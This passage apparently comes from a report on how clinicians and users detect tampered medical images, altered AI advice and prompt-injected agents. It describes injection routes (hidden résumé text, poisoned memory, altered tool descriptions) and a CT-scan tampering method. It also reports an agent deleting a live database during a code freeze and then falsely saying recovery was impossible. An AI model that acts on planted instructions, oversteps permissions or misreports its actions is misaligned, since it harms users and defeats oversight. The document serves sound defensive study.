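The trial's registration, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the researchers planned to calculate the light. They would ask three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, how confident each was in the recommendation, and take the average:

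rating = (Claude's confidence + Gemini's confidence + GPT's confidence) / 3

The light is red if the rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 85% (an invented figure), confidences of 60%, 65% and 90% would average 72% and turn the light red.

GPT-5.1 wrote the advice and is also one of the three raters, so only two raters are independent of the adviser. If GPT-5.1 were 100% confident in its own answer, the light would turn red only if the other two averaged below 77.5%, since (100 + 77.5 + 77.5) / 3 = 85. Without GPT-5.1 on the panel, the light would turn red whenever the other two averaged below 85%.

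Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The improvement is statistically significant, but the interval ranges from a marginal gain to one about as large as the loss in the earlier trial. The two trials aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one used a different model and compared wrong advice with right advice, so these results don't show that the warning recovered half of that loss.

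A copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026) lists up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis and at most one for any other single item, such as a finding that supports a diagnosis. So a physician who adopts ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis loses far more points than one who misses a detail. But we can't tell from the 7.6 points how often the light stopped someone from adopting a wrong diagnosis. We also can't tell which part of the warning worked, because every physician in the group received both.

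### When the light would fail

Averaging three models helps most when they make different mistakes. For example, if each model is confidently wrong about 20% of bad recommendations and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same bad recommendation only 0.8% of the time. If they all learned the same mistake from the medical literature, they could miss it together up to 20% of the time. The light would then be orange or even green, and a physician might accept the answer more readily than with no light.

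The errors that the researchers planted in the trial's advice were probably easier for the panel to detect than natural ones, because GPT-5.1 was rating text it might never have produced. GPT-5.1 is more likely to accept its own mistakes, and models trained on similar material may accept them too. The results are therefore better evidence about an assistant whose answers someone has altered than about one that errs at the limit of its competence.

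Even against tampering, the light's usefulness depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker changes only the advice, the raters can compare it with a true description of the patient. But if the description itself is false, all three models read the same false blood result and can reasonably approve the wrong treatment. A fault in the link to the laboratory would have the same effect. An attacker who controls the page that displays the advice can also turn the light green directly.

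The light also produces false alarms. ChatGPT's usual accuracy is an average over easy and difficult cases, so a correct answer to a difficult case can easily fall below it. A red light is a useful prompt for the physician to check the answer, but it looks the same whether the cause is a difficult case, a model's mistake or a planted mistake.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The experimenters wrote the errors in Qazi's trials, and the same text could have come from a compromised assistant or from an ordinary error. The trials measured whether physicians reached the right diagnosis, not what they thought had gone wrong with ChatGPT, so a participant who rejected the advice as a typical chatbot error would have scored as well as one who suspected sabotage. In the study that Hudes describes, 2 of 225 physicians detected manipulated advice, which suggests that few would have identified sabotage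 without help.

The type of case in which an error occurs might help a physician tell tampering from ordinary error. A model's own mistakes should be more common in rare or complicated cases, whereas an attacker can plant an error in a simple one. An assistant that usually handles chest infections well and suddenly recommends a dangerous drug for one would deserve more suspicion than one that misses a rare metabolic disease. This is weak evidence, though, because language models also make odd mistakes on easy questions, and these trials did not test whether physicians could use it.

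Sebin and Karaman Sebin report on errors that occurred naturally in AI advice at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits in which clinicians had AI advice and judged the advice actively harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those 115 visits, the harmful recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes.

Clinicians did not follow roughly four in ten harmful recommendations. They may have reached some of the others on their own, in which case the results overstate how much they relied on the system. A later trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm that the researchers attributed to the system. A wrong recommendation in the notes does not always injure the patient, who may recover anyway or return before the mistake causes harm.

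### Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

In all these cases, the doctor could compare the advice with the patient's own findings. That safeguard disappears if somebody has altered the findings. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds or removes signs of lung cancer in CT scans, which are three-dimensional images made from stacks of X-ray slices.

The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle and uses one of two neural networks to fill the gap. The researchers trained one network on cubes with large nodules, round lumps that can be a sign of cancer, so it draws a nodule that blends into the surrounding tissue. They trained the other on cubes with only tiny, harmless nodules, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking lung. The software then adds grain to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back.

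To show that an intruder could do this, the team got permission to secretly connect a device to a working hospital's network and intercepted scans on their way from the scanner. Hospitals commonly leave this internal traffic unencrypted. Possible motives include insurance fraud and a form of ransom in which the attacker alters a few scans and charges the hospital to reveal which ones.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that any were false. They spent about 10 minutes on each.

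| Scans | Readings | Readers diagnosed cancer | Readers found no cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real, healthy | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Real, with cancer | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Cancer added | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| Cancer removed | 90 | 9 | 81 |

These counts come from the study's patient-level results. Its summary figures for removal are somewhat higher, at 94% and 95.8%.

The radiologists were right in 59 of 60 readings of real scans, so they were competent, and they correctly read what the altered scans showed. Only one of them, when asked afterwards, mentioned anything abnormal, which was some noise near a removed cancer. A cancer-detection program that had won a $1 million competition found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with nodules removed. A hospital that used such a program as a second opinion would have gained little protection, since the program read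 the same altered file.

### Radiologists who knew about the attack

Mirsky and colleagues then told the three radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the altered places in another 20 scans. The radiologists' accuracy was 61% for added cancers and 39% for removed ones. Knowing about the attack reduced its success rate from 99.2% to 70% for added cancers, but only from 95.8% to 90% for removed ones.

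Radiologists can examine an added nodule, and one radiologist recognized several as fake after noticing a pattern. A removed nodule leaves only ordinary-looking lung, with nothing to attract attention. Pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator similarly overlooked a glideslope indicator that had disappeared from the display.

The detailed results for removal are worse than 39% suggests. The radiologists identified 2 of 30 removals, a hit rate of 7%, and wrongly reported a removal at 5 of 23 places that nobody had touched, a false-alarm rate of 22%. That gives

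d′ = z(0.07) − z(0.22) ≈ −0.7.

Guessing gives a d′ of zero, and these readers scored slightly below that. With so few readings, the difference may be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that they could see where a cancer had been.

The researchers argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely. This is fairly convincing for the readers who hadn't been warned, since they misread almost all the altered scans in the same way, but less so for the forewarned readers, because one of them spotted something the other two missed. A group of 20 might include several who could learn to see the pattern and teach it.

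Forewarning can also harm patients, because a radiologist who thinks a real cancer may be fake could delay treatment. The radiologists also reported low confidence in their decisions, and Mirsky and colleagues suspect that many radiologists would keep such doubts to themselves.

### X-rays without a patient

In a newer study, the fake images were entirely synthetic. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists from six countries 264 X-rays, half of them real. The X-rays came in two sets. ChatGPT generated the fakes in one set, which covered various parts of the body, and a model called RoentGen generated those in the other, which showed only chests.

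The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing its purpose. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that 7 of the 17 recognised that some images were synthetic when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Once they knew, they correctly told real images from fake ones 75% of the time for the ChatGPT set and 70% for the chest set.

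Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. Radiologists who specialised in bones and joints scored higher than the rest. Another reader study, by Cronshaw and Williams, found a similar figure, as the title of AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* indicates.

Seven of 17 is a much higher rate of spontaneous suspicion than Mirsky's team found, probably in large part because the fakes were of a different type. Tordjman says that synthetic X-rays often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones, very straight spines and lungs that match too well. Those signs appear throughout the image, whereas the altered CT scans were almost entirely genuine, including the imperfections of a real body. Publicity about AI images may also have made radiologists in 2026 quicker to suspect them, and being asked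 to judge image quality would have drawn their attention to texture.

Nearly all X-rays in a hospital are real, so a radiologist with 75% accuracy at spotting fakes would mostly suspect real images. If the radiologist catches 75% of fakes and wrongly suspects 25% of real images, a suspicion multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 3. Even if one image in 1,000 were fake, which seems far too high, a suspected image would have only about a 0.3% chance of being fake. The radiologist would suspect roughly 330 real images for each fake caught.

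Language models did not reliably tell the real images from the fakes. GPT-4o, which had generated the fakes, sorted 85% of the images correctly, and GPT-5 sorted 83% correctly. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro did little better than guessing. These were already older models when the study came out. Newer models may detect fakes better, but newer image generators may also produce fakes that are harder to detect.

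### A right reading of a false image

The radiologists in Tordjman's study also described what the X-rays showed. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that they were right about 92% of the time, with little difference between real and fake images.

Reading an image and judging whether it is authentic are evidently separate skills. Radiologists train for the first, which gives no protection against altered scans because a good reader of a false image reaches the diagnosis the forger intended. In Mirsky's study, the most experienced radiologist also rated the added cancers as the most dangerous.

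In the trials with wrong advice, by contrast, a physician could reject ChatGPT's diagnosis by reasoning from the patient's symptoms, without ever wondering whether the assistant was compromised. Mirsky's and Tordjman's teams compared false images only with sound ones, not with ordinary faults such as blurred scans or scans filed under the wrong patient.

### Checking the patient and checking the file

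A doctor who doubts a scan can order a new one, a biopsy or another test. The hospital can also check where the image came from and whether anyone has changed it.

Tordjman's team recommends that the scanner attach a cryptographic signature when it takes the image. The scanner calculates a short code from all the values in the image and signs it with a secret key. When a radiologist opens the file, the viewing software recalculates the code and compares it with the signed one. Changing even one value in the image changes the code, and an attacker without the key can't sign the new code. The team also suggests invisible watermarks that store the image's origin in the image itself.

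The table shows what one would expect from each kind of check. Nobody in these studies compared them directly.

| What went wrong | Examining the patient again | Checking the signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A doctor or AI misread a true scan | Can reveal the error | Shows nothing wrong |
| Staff filed the scan under another patient's name | Can reveal the error | Shows nothing wrong, unless the signature covers the name |
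| Somebody altered the scan after capture | Can reveal the error | Shows that the file has changed |
| Software changed the file harmlessly | Shows nothing wrong | Shows that the file has changed |
| Somebody altered the AI's advice but not the scan | Can reveal the error | Shows nothing wrong |

Examining the patient finds wrong diagnoses almost whatever their cause, which makes it the better protection for that patient. But it works much better for cancers added to a scan than for cancers removed from one. The radiologists thought that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and a biopsy would find no tumour. When a cancer has been removed and the scan looks healthy, nobody has a reason to order another test until the patient gets worse.

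Even a test result that contradicts the scan has innocent explanations. A doctor whose biopsy finds no cancer may conclude that the needle missed. Mirsky and colleagues also point out that some real lesions don't show up on other tests, so a negative test doesn't prove the scan false.

A new scan is more informative, because a large tumour cannot disappear overnight. If the tumour is missing the next day, either somebody altered the first file or it belonged to another patient. Comparing the ribs and blood vessels in the two scans could help show which happened. They should match if somebody altered the patient's own image, and differ if staff mixed up two patients.

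A repeat scan is an independent check only if it avoids the suspect network. Malicious software in the hospital's image store could add the same nodule again, and Mirsky's team found that an attacker could make a false nodule grow from one scan to the next. Scanning the patient at a second hospital would be safer, as would viewing the new image on the scanner itself before it is sent anywhere.

A failed signature is much better evidence of a changed file than a radiologist's impression, but it doesn't show whether the change was deliberate. Suppose that attackers alter one scan in 100,000 and that software for compressing or converting images breaks the signature on one in 1,000. Of every 101 failed signatures, 100 would then be harmless. The hospital can still check every failure by comparing the file with the original from the scanner. Compression would be unlikely to explain a difference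 confined to a small cube in one lung.

A valid signature shows that the image hasn't changed since the scanner signed it, so it offers no protection if an intruder controls the scanner. It also doesn't cover any advice an AI system later gives about the image. To check that advice, the hospital would need a record of the exact case description, any documents the assistant retrieved and the answer it first produced. Staff could then see whether the answer had changed on its way to the doctor, as it did in Qazi's trials, or whether the model had been wrong from the start.

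## People working with hijacked AI agents

The medical assistants in those trials only gave advice, and a physician decided what to do with it. An AI agent can also send emails, edit files, run programs and book travel for its user, often before the user has read anything, so an attacker who redirects it can do harm without misleading the user first.

### How a hidden note redirects an agent

An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model reads the user's request, plans a step and calls a tool, such as a web search or a mail program. The software adds the tool's result to the model's input, and the model then plans its next step. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes and documents that they search when a task seems to need it.

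The model behind an AI agent receives the user's request, web pages, stored notes and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous text. Labels in the text mark where each part came from, and the model should take orders from the user and treat web pages only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of a passage largely by how it sounds, whatever its label. In 1,000 attempts to get agents to leak data, the success rate was 2% when the model's internal signals showed the least confusion about the source, and 70% when they showed the most.

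Suppose a hiring manager asks an agent to rank five applicants, and one of them has put a note to the agent in an invisible layer of his résumé. The manager sees an ordinary page, but the agent reads all the text in the file, including the note, and ranks that applicant first. It gives fluent reasons, perhaps crediting him with qualifications he doesn't have.

Attackers can also hijack an agent through its memory or tools. A false guide planted among its stored documents can lead it to recommend malicious software weeks later. Each tool comes with a written description of how to use it, and an attacker who alters it can change what the agent does with the tool.

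The user may see no sign that an agent has been hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no hint of it. In one, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal inbox summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Dziemian and colleagues do not treat these rates as estimates of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because contestants could see the agent's conversation before they attacked, which real attackers seldom can.

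### Nine jobs with something wrong in each

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when their agent is working against them. They recruited 303 people online, about half of whom used AI daily, and gave each person three of nine jobs. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and the planted manipulations worked in 98.9% of trial runs.

| Job | Where the trouble came from | What the agent did |
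| --- | --- | --- |
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advertisement | Used an odd spelling |
| Choose between applicants | Hidden layer in a résumé | Favoured one candidate |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | Hidden text in the form | Gave a score that was far too high |
| Assess a programmer's code | A comment in the code | Gave a flawed assessment |
| Answer a question from the web | A malicious page | Stopped searching and invented citations |
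| Suggest a software package | A false guide in its memory | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Details carried over between tasks | Put health information in the flight booking |
| Answer emails | A malicious email | Sent out private data and deleted the evidence |
| Compare transport prices | An altered tool description | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. A static notice appeared once, at the start. A persistent reminder showed a small icon and a caution beside every reply. An interruptive alert appeared when the agent produced something suspicious and halted the work until the participant acknowledged the alert.

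For each job, Li and colleagues asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases with the static notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They correctly described the attack in 2.7% of cases with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert.

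The paper's description of its method lists groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit only the second set. With three jobs each, 183 people make 549 cases, and 47 of those is 8.6%. Adding 36 of 180 cases for the reminder and 45 of 180 for the alert gives 128 of 909, which matches the paper's overall rate of 14.1%. The paper does not explain how random assignment produced such unequal groups. If the researchers recruited the larger group at a different time, the people in it may have differed in other ways.

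The paper's best-known figure comes from its abstract, which says that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but this appears to be a share of cases. Elsewhere the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three jobs.

### Why noticing is easier than naming

Of the participants who noticed something, about a third identified the attack with the static notice (15 of 47, by the same arithmetic) and about two thirds with the alert (31 of 45). The alert seems to have helped people both notice a problem and identify the attack, though it had the advantage of appearing in jobs where something really was wrong. A commercial product could give the same help only if its software could recognise the attack.

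The sign of trouble is usually in the output, but the cause is in a file or setting that the user has no reason to open. A participant could look up the competitor's price and find that the fare was inflated, but would have had to read the tool's description to learn why.

The hiring manager has the same difficulty. If he compares the agent's praise with the résumé, he will see that a qualification is missing from the résumé, but the agent may have invented it or confused two applicants. He would learn more by copying the whole document into a plain-text editor, which could reveal hidden text. Hidden text addressed to a machine is hard to explain as an accident. He could also give the agent a copy containing only the visible text and see whether the ranking changes, repeating the test a few times because agents' answers vary. Li and colleagues did not test checks like these.

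Users have one advantage over security software because they know what they asked for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, such as a claim that the assistant already had permission to send replies. A detector that read only the email scored 0.59 at telling the paired emails apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether the request was legitimate depended on what the user had delegated. Users can often judge that at once if the agent shows them the action before taking it.

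### Who noticed

Participants who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed something odd in 24.3% of cases, compared with 6.9% for the rest. Those who had little trust in the agent during the job noticed in 23.2% of cases, compared with 7.0% for the rest. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that an active, questioning attitude protects people.

Noticing something wrong may have lowered the ratings, rather than the other way around. Participants gave these ratings after the job, in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything. Someone who had spotted a strange spelling in a cover letter would naturally rate the letter as less consistent and the agent as less trustworthy.

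Attitudes that people reported before starting are better evidence, but the paper's results on them conflict. Participants who noticed an attack had slightly lower initial trust in AI, at 3.68 on a five-point scale compared with 3.96. The p-value for this difference is 0.021 in the text and 0.007 in a table. For the habit of double-checking AI output, the two values are 0.045 and 0.054, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A separate analysis by case found no effect of initial trust. The results for bad experiences with AI are more consistent, since both analyses link them with noticing attacks more often. But people who have had such experiences may differ in other ways, such as how closely they read.

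The study also claims that people know which tasks are risky but do not act on this. Participants rated the manipulation of the depression questionnaire as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it in only 7.3% of cases. However, in the published sample questionnaire, the severity question first describes what the attacker had done. If the other questionnaires did the same, participants rated severity after learning of the attack, so the ratings do not show what they knew while working.

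That question could also have influenced later answers. Unless all the questions about noticing came first, participants already knew that somebody had manipulated an agent when they described their second and third jobs, which would probably have made them report more oddities.

### Technical experts

Participants with advanced technical skills noticed less than the others under every kind of warning. The rates were 6.8% versus 9.6% with the static notice, 18.4% versus 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% versus 26.5% with the alert. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's output and take the way it works for granted.

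The explanation is plausible, but after adjusting for the type of warning, the gap is only about 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, so chance could easily have produced it. That calculation treats each person's three answers as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers also gave the block of medical and programming jobs to people with relevant backgrounds, so the experts may have faced harder attacks on average.

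Experts noticed something in 0% of cases in one programming job and 9.1% in the other, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for non-experts. These percentages would fit groups of 22 experts and 37 non-experts. If those were the group sizes, three more cases of an expert noticing something would have removed both gaps. The difference by education is statistically stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of cases, and people with less education did in 10.7%. However, an advanced degree is not necessarily in a technical field, so this difference does not show how technical expertise affects detection.

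Skill helped in an experiment with ordinary errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write small programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. Beginners fixed 17% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the advanced group had only seven people.

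The results may differ partly because a skilled programmer can see that code breaks a requirement, but ordinary programming skill doesn't lead anyone to ask who wrote the guide that the agent consulted. The instructions also differed. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

### Interruptions and the cost of checking

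Only 24% of the people who received the static notice said they had seen it, so for most of them it was much like having no warning. An alert that stops the work is harder to miss, but its benefit varied greatly between jobs.

| Job | Noticed with static notice | Noticed with interruptive alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
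| Transport prices | 7.9% | 15% |

If the 60 people who had the alert were split evenly among the jobs, about 20 did each one, so 15% is about three people. The differences between jobs are still large. Li and colleagues attribute them to the time and effort a person needs to check whether a warning is justified. Rereading a letter takes seconds, but checking a fare means leaving the agent and finding the price elsewhere. In the email job, the agent had deleted the reply that would have shown something was wrong.

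The programming experiment gives a rough idea of how long checking an agent's work takes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Someone who gave an agent 30 such tasks a day and spent five more minutes on each would spend an extra two and a half hours a day. Few people would do that for long if the agent was nearly always right.

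Designers can make a warning easier to check by including the evidence in it. If an alert shows the competitor's own price beside the agent's figure, the user has almost nothing to look up. That price has to come from an independent check, or it will only confirm the false figure. The coloured light that physicians saw beside ChatGPT's advice was also quick to read, but a doctor who saw red still had to find out what was wrong.

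The effect of an interruption may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small. The programs also varied in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

### When a warning increases trust

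In the groups that had the reminder or the alert, people who missed the attack often reported that their trust in the agent had risen. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues suggest that these users took the warning as a sign of a well-made system.

This could be reasonable if the warnings were reliable. A person who expects the software to interrupt when something is wrong can relax when it doesn't. But if the software misses an attack, that person may scrutinize the attack less than they would have without a warning system.

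The study reports that participants enjoyed the sessions with the alert, and concludes that they valued the interruption. Its figures suggest a less encouraging reading, because the high ratings came from people who missed the attack despite the alert. They rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while those who had the alert and noticed the attack gave it 3.96, close to the ratings of people who noticed under the other warnings.

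Li and colleagues also propose training people with simulated attacks, because over 90% of those who noticed an attack under the reminder or the alert said they would be more careful in future. However, these participants were only stating an intention, just after a session about manipulated agents. In the programming experiment, people fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had performed. Practice with feedback may therefore help, although some of the gain could come from familiarity with the set-up.

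### The missing ordinary error

Every job in Li's study contained a planted problem, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate. If participants had also answered "yes" or "unsure" in 8% of cases with a sound agent, the 8.6% under the static notice would show almost no ability to detect attacks. The study also cannot measure how well people tell compromise from ordinary error, because no group saw an ordinary error with the same visible result as an attack.

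In one of the nine jobs, the agent put health information into a flight booking because the software failed to keep two tasks apart. The paper describes no attacker, so by this report's definitions it was a malfunction, but the study counts it as an attack. A participant who correctly called it a privacy bug could have been scored as missing the attack, depending on how the researchers marked the answers.

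The programming experiment, by contrast, included ordinary errors but no attacks. It shows that people miss subtle mistakes even when no attacker is involved. Participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some of the failures in Li's study may therefore have had little to do with deception and come instead from people being bad at checking the agent's work in general.

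Nobody appears to have replicated Li's study yet, and the closest experiments study different things. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examines how people find errors in the work of agents that operate a computer. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compares people who use manipulative websites themselves with people who supervise an agent on the same kind of site. A direct test would show some participants a fare inflated by an altered tool description and others the same wrong fare caused by an agent's misreading. Both groups could then open the files and logs, and would be asked to name the cause.

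### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, which gives the user a chance to stop a hijacked agent before it does harm. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game based on these permission requests. Players had 60 seconds to approve or deny an agent's commands, about a third of which were dangerous. They made about 409,000 decisions in over 40,000 plays.

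The average player missed about one threat in three. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the disk, but 35.0% of those that reached outside the project, for example to read stored passwords. The command they missed most often ran a project script with the harmless name "analyze". Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the script sent data to an outside server and the game displayed the script's contents just above the request.

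Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of routine requests to clear out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* acknowledges that the game is not a controlled study and that a few people sent in faked scores. Players chose to take part, knew that they were looking for threats and were racing a clock. At work, threats are much rarer and come without warning.

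Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to those conditions, involving the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

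The players missed a third of threats, while the testers missed 86%. The people and commands differed, but expecting an attack probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic says people approve 97% of the agent's requests in ordinary use. In an earlier engineering article, it put the figure at roughly 93% and said that users pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

Approving most requests is not careless in itself, since most are safe. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, as ordinary users apparently do, their d′ would be z(0.136) − z(0.03), or about 0.8, which indicates a weak ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so this estimate is a guess.

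Anthropic published the test to support having a second program review commands in its product instead of asking the user to approve each one. That program blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving, which may have made the program look better by comparison. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming requests but wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

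People in the game and the test did not have to say why the agent requested permission to run a dangerous command. An agent might try to delete a home directory because of a hidden instruction or because it took a request to clean up too literally. Denying permission is right in both cases, but if the cause was a hidden instruction, the user also has to find and remove the document that contained it, or the agent may read it again on the next task.

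## AI assistants that changed or overstepped in 2025 and 2026

The researchers in those tests knew what they had planted, but when a commercial AI assistant misbehaves, users see only its output, and the developer holds most of the records that could explain it. In five incidents between May 2025 and July 2026, the developer later said publicly what had happened, so people's first impressions can be compared with that account.

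Four of the five incidents involved products: Anthropic's assistant Claude, xAI's chatbot Grok, a software-building agent from Replit, and Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs in a code editor. In the fifth, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Incident | What people saw | What some suspected | What the developer found | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
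| Grok, May 2025 | Replies about South African politics to unrelated questions | An instruction to raise the topic | An unauthorised change to its instructions | xAI's internal investigation |
| Replit, July 2025 | A deleted database and a false claim that it was lost for good | A lie | An agent had deleted live data | The recovery worked |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Nothing wrong in use | Tampering, after researchers saw the code | An intruder's code in an official release | The code and its history |
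| Claude, August 2025 | Worse answers, on and off | Deliberate reduction in quality | Three software faults | Deployment records and tests |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An intrusion by AI agents | An unknown attacker | OpenAI's own agents | Matching records at two companies |

### Three faults behind one complaint

In August 2025, some Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. One user's post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (I Like Kill Nerds, 2025), described poorer edits, lost context and contradictions in the coding version. Others accused Anthropic of reducing quality on purpose. The company denied this in a 9 September update to its incident page, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), and described two bugs. Willison (2025) noted that the update addressed the accusations directly. Eight days later, Anthropic's *A postmortem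 of three recent issues* (2025) described three bugs.

From 5 August, the first bug sent some ordinary requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and two days later, in the worst hour, the share reached 16%.

The second bug put wrong words into answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then picks one at random, mostly from the likely ones. From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong. An English answer could contain a Thai word, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error.

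The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. The software used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens quickly, and the bug sometimes made the shortcut drop the most probable one. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 (the company gives both the 25th and the 26th), they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the compiler bug.

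All three bugs could make Claude seem careless, but they affected different models on different dates. People who encountered the routing error tended to encounter it again, because their follow-up messages usually went to the same server.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produced contradictory reports. Suppose 5% of normal answers are disappointing, compared with 50% of answers from the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall share of disappointing answers rises only to about 5.4%. If 16% do, it rises to about 12%. But a user whose requests keep going to the wrong server gets a disappointing answer half the time, while a colleague whose requests go to the right one sees no change.

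The same arithmetic helps explain why tests could miss the problem. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone shifts a 5% error rate by about one percentage point, enough to hide a rise of 0.4 points. Anthropic says its tests were noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

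The users were right that quality had dropped, but probably wrong that Anthropic had lowered it to save money. Some English answers contained Thai words, and cost-cutting would give a company little reason to add them. Engineers also isolated the fault behind the third bug in a short piece of code, which gave correct results on an ordinary processor. This is good evidence that the bugs were real, but outsiders would need access to Anthropic's servers to check whether it had also reduced quality in other ways.

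### A deleted database and a false statement

Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was using Replit's agent in July 2025 when it deleted his live database. He said the agent did this during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and said this should never be possible.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible in this case. He added that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually. Either way, the agent was wrong that the data was gone. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad also said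 the company had backups.

The deletion was an unauthorised action, since the agent went beyond what Lemkin had permitted and nobody has reported an outside attacker. The statement about recovery was at least a competence error. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent had apparently tried to cover up what it did and had "lied", but to lie, a speaker has to believe the statement is false and want the listener to accept it. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered two explanations, that the agent had made the answer up or that it was unaware of the recovery options.

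The Replit agent's logs could help show whether it was mistaken or covering up the deletion when it said no backups existed. If it had opened a list of backups just before, ignorance would be a poor explanation. Operators could also ask a fresh copy of the agent, with no deletion in its history, whether Replit can restore a database. If that copy also said no, the original answer was probably an ordinary mistake. The statement was also a strange way to cover up a deletion, because it made the damage look worse than it was, although it could have discouraged Lemkin from looking further.

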